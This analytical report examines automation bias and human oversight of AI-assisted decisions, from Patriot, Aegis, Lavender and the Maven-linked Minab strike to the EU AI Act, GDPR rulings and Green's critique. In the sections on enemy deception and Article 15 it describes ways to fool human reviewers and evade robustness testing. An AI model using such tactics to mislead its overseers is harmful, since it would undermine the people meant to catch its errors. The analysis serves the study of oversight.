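Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It follows each object on radar as a "track" and identifies it as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, its speed, its electronic emissions and its answer to a radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the work is divided in each of Patriot's modes.

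| Mode | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual identification | Shows the track and its data | Decides what the object is |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track | Works from the label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies threats and ranks them | Orders the launch |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can stop the engagement |

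During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified allied aircraft in two incidents and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification friend or foe (IFF) functions, which are meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. As a result, the crews' screens showed friendly aircraft with the wrong identification.

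In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to the CSET report, the board found a chain of human and machine failures and blamed the system's displays, software, procedures and operating philosophy, which did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics also faulted the training, which consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to trust the system.

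In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. That approval did not prevent the error. An operator who doubted the system's label would have had to quickly identify the aircraft from the same radar and IFF data that had produced the label.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as automation bias, but an operator could have had good reasons to fire. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery and the system mislabels 0.5% of them as missiles, while the enemy fires five real ones. The system would give ten warnings, half of them false. Firing on a false warning may kill an aircrew of two, but ignoring a real one may kill everyone at the battery. A crew that weighed those risks would fire all ten times and shoot down five allied aircraft. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would save some aircraft but let some missiles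 through. Better identification, or a link to a unit with a different view of the sky, could reduce both kinds of loss.

### The opposite mistake on an Aegis ship

The US Navy's Aegis system has modes much like Patriot's, but the Navy gives people a larger role in decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact.

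In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend. The crew relied too little on their system's identification, the opposite of the Patriot crews' mistake.

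Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach removes the risk, which follows directly from the accidents. They also conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how people use automation. This is plausible but harder to establish from a handful of incidents 15 years apart, especially without knowing how often crews in either service corrected the system or rightly left it alone. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe how the *Vincennes* crew had trained. Giving people more say does not necessarily make them slower to shoot. Under the same manual, sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF response does not arrive.

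### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice affects a similar decision. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and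 training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have contradicted people in about half of those rounds. If people changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who got every practice round right also switched less (18%) than those who got none right (over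 25%).

However, the study mainly measured whether participants switched their answers, and a switch could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. Even without a time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone who cannot do the task to take the advice of a well-tested adviser. The curve therefore shows who is open to advice, but not whether they accept too much of it.

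The researchers tested members of the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Two of them later checked that assumption in a study with Laura Resnick Samotin. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of wrong advice covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

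| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes closest to showing how often people accepted wrong advice, but it understates how often they gave up a right answer, because people who were already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35%. Officers may well resist bad advice better than the nine-country survey suggests.

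Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, and they took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. None of the cadets faced a real attack or had spent months using a system that was nearly always right.

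The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which it interprets as widespread aversion to algorithms. That figure appears to include rounds where the participant's first answer was already right and the advice agreed with it. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it roughly 90% of the time it was given, which is too often for distrust to explain.

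The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is usually sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the untested one, so a false assurance about a system's testing could mislead people with this training too.

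### The dispute over Lavender

Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Journalists reported that Lavender produced names of possible targets, that people had only seconds to check each one, and that the error rate was about 10%. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats that error rate as an established fact. The Israeli military has denied the allegations and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim about seconds is probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. No independent test of Lavender is public.

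Even if the 10% figure is accurate, its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of. It could mean that one in ten people on the list was not a militant. But a *false-positive rate*, the term Republic World uses, is strictly the share of non-militants whom the system wrongly flags. If there were 30,000 militants among a million adults, a 10% false-positive rate would put 97,000 non-militants on the list. Even if the system also found every militant, the list would include more than three non-militants for each one.

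The remedy also depends on how much time reviewers had, which is disputed. If they had only seconds, they could read a name and a score but not the intelligence behind them, and more time might have helped. Commanders may also, or instead, have accepted a low level of confidence. In that case, a reviewer who followed the rules would still have approved many wrong names, and commanders would have needed to raise the confidence threshold.

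### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump had suggested Iran was to blame. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

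The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by then, so the public account of the causes depends on anonymous officials. Several news reports agree on the details, but this is weak confirmation because they relay the same Bloomberg investigation.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

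US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise each one. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence.

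Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also states there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. The company says that finding such problems was not its job. If a program never checks for outdated intelligence, the lack of a warning is not evidence that the intelligence is current. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it said that it had already found anomalies. The feature should catch some errors, but it will also give staff a better reason to rely on the absence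 of a warning, so they need to know how many outdated entries it misses.

Any estimate of how much difference AI made at Minab is still an inference. The database entry would have been wrong in any software, and planners without Maven might have approved the same target from it. But without Maven they probably could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and they might have had more time for this one. Former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

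A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but that doesn't establish that AI was responsible, since the number or type of strikes may have changed at the same time.

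### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

Maven's users could ask it questions in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model. Newsmax mentions only this conversational use, but Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, states that Claude also recommended targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities.

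Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and his administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven because it depended on the model too heavily to remove it during a conflict. Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits alleging unlawful treatment. By April, the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements.

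Anthropic's restriction on weapons covered strikes without human control. If commanders make every targeting decision, as the Pentagon maintains, the restriction would not have prevented a strike like the one on Minab. The episode also exposed a weakness in human control. Commanders may be free to reject any single recommendation but unable to stop using the system, because they no longer have the staff to plan as quickly without it.

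### When the enemy supplies the evidence

An enemy can influence a targeting system without breaking into it. Patriot and Aegis judge an aircraft partly by where it flies, how fast it goes and what it emits, all of which its pilot can change. An army can hide a real launcher so that nobody proposes it as a target, or build a fake one to attract missiles. It could also make a civilian building look military, hoping that an attack on it will discredit the attacker. Many decoys would use up reviewers' time.

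A human reviewer helps if she has evidence that the enemy would have to fake separately. An inflatable tank may look real in a photograph, but it leaves no tracks and has no warm engine. If the reviewer's screen shows only the word "tank", she can't check for either. The more than 150 data inputs that Maven combines offer good protection against decoys only if they are independent. If ten of them repeat one old database entry, as may happen with a site like the Minab school, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that entry.

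ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that vulnerability to an adversary is a design problem, not an operator's problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract. The point about fixed conditions is right for sensors and displays, which a crew can't redesign during an attack. But staffing and procedures can still change later, for better or worse, as the cuts to the civilian-harm teams illustrate.

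None of the cases here involves a documented deception of the software and its human reviewer by an enemy.

| Case | What went wrong | Role of the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Accident: the crew misread or ignored a correct identification | Documented: it was right |
| Patriot, 2003 | Accident: crews acted on false identities | Documented: it contributed to the misidentification |
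| Lavender | Disputed | Disputed |
| Minab, 2026 | Accident caused by outdated intelligence, according to anonymous officials | Inferred: staff may have relied on it for a check it did not perform |

Armies have strong reasons to hide that they were fooled, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that deception fails. The accidents at least suggest what an enemy might try. If an outdated label can survive for years and pass several reviews, a false label that an enemy planted might survive just as long.

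### What US policy asks of the person

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves open how long a person should spend on a target and which evidence they must see. A Patriot missile operator who presses a button because the screen shows "hostile" has exercised some judgement, and the rule doesn't settle whether it was enough.

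It is also unclear which systems the directive should cover. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Maven proposes targets to people and does not fire anything, so a rule written for weapons may have little effect on how officers use it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved new rules, which both chambers of Congress would have to pass for them to become law.

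The Pentagon's guidance has begun to describe a smaller role for people. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

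Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But moving to human monitoring would be a substantial change, because the person would have only a veto, as in Patriot's automatic mode. At the pace of the first day in Iran, one person monitoring every strike would have had about 86 seconds for each.

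## Does a legal duty of human oversight make decisions safer?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not define how much human judgement is appropriate. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, is more specific about what civilian overseers must be able to do. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. An oversight duty makes decisions safer only if it leads organisations to change how reviewers work in ways that help them catch more errors.

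### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Most of this duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

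These rules cover some of what a reviewer needs in order to catch an error, but leave a lot to interpretation.

| What the reviewer needs | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence from outside the system | She can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether she can see the original scan, file or log |
| Time | She has the "necessary support" | How many cases she handles in a day |
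| Skill | She has competence and training | How anyone establishes that she can spot a wrong output |
| Authority | She can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Whether rejecting an output takes more effort than accepting it |

A strict regulator could close most of these gaps by relying on the word "effectively". If a reviewer has 15 seconds per case and no access to the file, it is hard to argue that she oversees the decisions effectively. But the measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a warning and an override button are enough.

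Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system makes recommendations. But awareness is a modest goal. The students in the flight simulator knew their aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating a language model's output, yet both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong. Providers also have little control over conditions that encourage over-reliance, such as a hospital's staffing.

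The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed a related duty on AI literacy that applies to all providers and deployers. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent and trained under a separate requirement.

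### Two people for a face match

The Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A wrong match in policing, migration, border control or asylum can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, but the rule does not apply in these areas where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

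The benefit of a second person depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each verifier accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But some false matches are harder to spot than others. If half are look-alikes that each verifier accepts 55% of the time, and the other half are obvious errors that each accepts 5% of the time, the average for one verifier is still 30%. The share that both accept is then

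0.5 × 0.55² + 0.5 × 0.05² ≈ 0.15.

An attacker who always uses a look-alike gets past both verifiers about 30% of the time (0.55²), so two verifiers catch this attacker no more often than one catches the average accidental error. Even without an attacker, false matches from a face search will often be look-alikes, because the software picks the most similar face on file.

The second check also increases the number of true matches wrongly rejected. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and the mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree rejects 19% of them.

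It is also unclear how separate the two checks must be. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two verifiers to be the person operating the system, and both to work for the same organisation. If the second verifier sees the software's confidence score and her colleague's approval before she looks at the faces, she has two reasons to agree besides the faces themselves. A deployer that wanted the full benefit of the second check would hide both until she had answered.

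### Does Article 15 protect the overseer?

Article 15 covers security and requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the article also lists attacks specific to AI. The list includes tampering with training data or the model, altering inputs to make the model fail, and attempting to extract confidential information, but not manipulating the person who reads the output.

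However, the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty is broader. The table gives one reading of how its wording applies to the six points where an attacker can influence a decision at a security desk. The duty does not yet apply, so no court has had to enforce it.

| What the attacker changes | Does Article 15 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Input data | Yes, on the list |
| Model or training data | Yes, on the list |
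| Recommendation, between the model and the screen | Probably, because the attacker alters an output |
| Explanation | Probably, if an explanation counts as an output |
| Order of the queue | Yes if the attacker tampers with the ranking, less clearly if he only sends in many alerts |
| Reviewer's workload | Doubtful, because the weakness is in the staffing |

The word "use" could extend the duty further. If an attacker makes the assistant fail visibly so that analysts ignore its next real alarm, the attacker has changed how analysts use it. A regulator could reasonably treat this as an attack on the system, even though the assistant's later output is correct.

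Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a system with fixed, human-written rules replaced the AI model. Most attacks on the reviewer would still work after that change. An analyst with too many alerts will miss some of them whether a neural network or a simple rule ranked them. Such attacks are therefore harder to bring under the part of Article 15 with the most detailed duties, although the general duty may still apply.

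The required remedies are also a poor fit. Article 15 requires both technical and organisational measures against accidental errors, but only technical solutions against attacks. Countering a flood of harmless alerts partly takes organisational measures, such as extra staff or a limit on cases per person. Deployers must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could use those instructions to set a maximum number of cases per reviewer. But few providers are likely to set a limit that makes their product more expensive to use.

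Article 15 concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties. It does not obviously cover an employee with legitimate access, or a vendor who writes misleading explanations to hide its product's bias, as in the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani. Other duties, such as those on transparency, might cover these cases.

Testing may also overlook the reviewer. Nolte and colleagues describe how machine learning researchers often measure robustness by how far a model's accuracy falls on altered data. An attacker could escape detection by this measure by leaving accuracy almost unchanged and moving the errors to cases where people tend to accept them. Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by an overall judgement that draws on several fields, including the study of how people use computers. Their list of components includes the user interface,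 which at least gives an assessor a reason to test how reviewers use it.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems applied in October 2026. The European Union had postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Systems listed by use, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
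| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when Article 14 starts to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit-scoring product released in 2027 for years, even if it does not meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

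Medical software may face lighter duties than the AI Act originally set. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already provide equal or better protection, and the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, may then be limited. Whether this weakens oversight will depend on how strictly the Commission judges whether the protection is equal.

### When a score counts as the decision

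Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

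Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organizations an incentive to add a person for appearance's sake. If an official approves every score without reading the file, her employer can claim that a human made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. The Court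 of Justice reasoned that treating scoring only as preparation would leave a gap in people's protection.

How strongly a lender must rely on the score is less clear. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not prove heavy reliance. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 such applicants, its loan officers might have refused 90 of them from the files alone. Similarly, in the Spanish consultation trial, doctors who had not seen the AI's wrong diagnosis often made the same one. To measure the score's influence, a bank would have to hide it from some loan officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw it.

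The ruling concerns who must respect people's rights, and it does not require the bank's staff to get better at spotting bad scores. But it reduces the legal benefit of adding a reviewer who changes nothing. This fits Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument, summarised by Spatola, that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

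Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the UK version of Article 22, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, obtain human intervention and contest them. Guidance on meaningful involvement issued in 2020 by the UK's data protection regulator required reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. An organisation whose reviewers never overrule the system would struggle to show that it meets such a standard, though a very accurate system might also produce few overrides.

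In the United States, states have taken the lead. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among those developing rules for public-sector AI that include human review, according to Spatola. Arizona's HB 2175, a 2025 law that took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software.

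Arizona's rule is more concrete than Article 14 because it specifies the reviewer and the decision. It doesn't set a minimum review time, so an insurer could still give its medical director hundreds of denials a day. It also covers only denials, so no medical director has to look at a fraudulent claim that the software wrongly approves. That is sensible in a law meant to protect patients, but fraudsters want approvals, which the law allows software to make alone.

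### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

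His first claim is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often fail to improve on the algorithm. Working conditions make this worse. *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a news item from his university, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

His second claim follows from the first. If a law treats human review as a safeguard, an agency can buy a flawed system, point to the reviewer and consider the problem solved. The rule then makes the system look legitimate without correcting its faults, and gives vendors and managers someone else to blame. Without a reviewer to point to, the agency might have tested the software more thoroughly or decided not to buy it.

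Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before it uses the system, instead of on an official reviewing hundreds of files.

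### What officials and judges do with scores

The best evidence against the first claim comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Software gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made it miscalculate some inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

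Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong than when it was right, even in cases where the software's default was to investigate and staff needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. Their decisions had moved closer to the software's scores after the county introduced it, so they had not simply ignored it.

The fault created something like a natural experiment, because the decisions were real and nobody had planted the errors. Staff probably caught some of the wrong scores because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, but they did not catch them all. A reviewer who sees only a score and a summary lacks that evidence.

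Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for a different weakness, which they call selective adherence: following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance.

| Participants | Followed an algorithm more than a human expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
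| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 members of the public | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No evidence | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The middle column shows that people treated an algorithm's advice much like an expert's, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports for doctors. It does not show that they resisted bad advice. The last column matters more for oversight. If reviewers override harsh predictions about one ethnic group but accept them about another, an organisation's average override rate could look acceptable even though human review made its decisions less fair.

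The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and officials may differ from the public for other reasons. If they are right, a well-publicised scandal had the effect that a legal duty to be "aware" of bias is meant to have, and that effect might fade.

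*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk score estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. The researchers randomly determined whether the judge would receive the score, and analysed 1,891 cases. Providing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what the arrested people did afterwards. The results tentatively suggest that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

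A judge who gives a score little weight is fairly safe from its errors but also gains little from it. A later analysis of the same court, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. The person made better decisions than the software here, unlike in many of the medical experiments.

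Green's first claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about people, but the exceptions support a narrower version. The Pennsylvania staff and the Wisconsin judge each had their own information about the case and a decision to make with or without the software. Many human-oversight rules also apply to reviewers who have neither. None of these studies involved an attacker.

### Who takes the blame?

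Green's second claim is partly about responsibility, as is Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which an operator with little control takes the blame for a system's failure. The operator protects the people who built or bought the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside the car. Elish wrote in 2019, as quoted by The Straits Times, that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

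In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Facial-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's security video. Investigators then put his photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked him out. Green uses the case to illustrate how authorities blame the operators when a system like this fails.

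The investigators deserved some of the blame, because they could have checked where Williams was at the time, and they had more control than the operators in the clearest examples of a crumple zone. But blaming only them leaves out the decision to give them software that produces plausible false matches, and the procedure that treated the line-up as independent confirmation. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing his photo with that video was likely to see the resemblance too. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest people solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one.

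A reviewer who expects to be held responsible for a decision has a reason to check it, and a legal duty with no consequences would be easy to ignore. But the threat of punishment works only if the reviewer could have done better. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, mentioned in The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. When failures are that common, punishing the individuals who fail will do much less to prevent them than changing the system they supervise.

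Defenders of human oversight also argue, against Green, that the alternative may be worse. If a legislature repealed a duty of human review, an agency might keep the software and dismiss the reviewers, which in Dane County would have made bail decisions less accurate. Green would answer that the agency might never have adopted the software without the appearance of a safeguard. The dispute depends on what agencies do when the law doesn't let them rely on a human reviewer. Green's survey of policies can't settle it, because the survey shows what lawmakers assumed but doesn't show which systems agencies would otherwise have rejected.

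Another answer is that people do more than catch errors, since they can also listen to a claimant, explain a refusal and consider circumstances the software does not record. These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but they do not make that person a reliable check on the software. A law that requires human contact for these reasons may still need some other protection against wrong recommendations.

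Green's proposal also allows an agency to use human oversight if the evidence supports it. A weakness is that public approval comes before an agency adopts a system, while staffing, caseloads and attackers change afterwards. An agency could win approval with ten reviewers and later cut them to three, much as the Pentagon reduced its civilian-harm teams.

### How would anyone know that the duty works?

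*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button, that the manual mentions automation bias and that the reviewer has taken a course. But all three could have been true for many of the reviewers who accepted wrong advice in experiments.

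In an experiment, an assessor would plant wrong recommendations in a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer accepts. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers accept fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations, the assessor needs 29 planted errors with none accepted, or 46 with one accepted. That is manageable for one test, but separate results for hard cases, inexperienced staff and the end of a shift would each require about as many more.

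Whether the duty makes decisions safer depends largely on technical standards that are still to come. When a provider follows an approved standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. If the standard on human oversight is a checklist, most providers will have little reason to test whether reviewers can do the job. If it requires them to measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice, they will have to run that test, which is close to what Green demands of agencies.

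None of the studies of officials and judges compared reviewers who worked under a legal duty of oversight with similar reviewers who did not. The exemption for older systems could make this comparison possible after December 2027, because some private companies will be using new products that must meet Article 14 while others still use older ones that do not have to. The comparison would be imperfect because the newer products will probably also be more accurate. Researchers would have to give both groups of reviewers the same wrong recommendations and count how many each group accepted.

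## Which defences have been shown to work?

A law can require human oversight, but organisations still have to make it work. They can change the interface, add another reader, train or test their reviewers, reduce their caseloads, or remove reviewers from the process. The table grades these defences by how researchers have tested them.

| Defence | Best evidence so far | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
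| Making people think before they see or accept advice | Mixed results in experiments on people | Tested only against accidental errors |
| Explanations that make checking easy | People accepted fewer wrong answers on hard puzzles | Tested only against accidental errors |
| An AI second opinion | Clinicians scored higher than without AI | Tested only against accidental errors |
| A warning beside the advice | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher | Tested on planted errors that nobody had tailored to the reviewers |
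| A separate check of each claim | Clearly helped one of two language models | Tested against misleading claims, but not on people |
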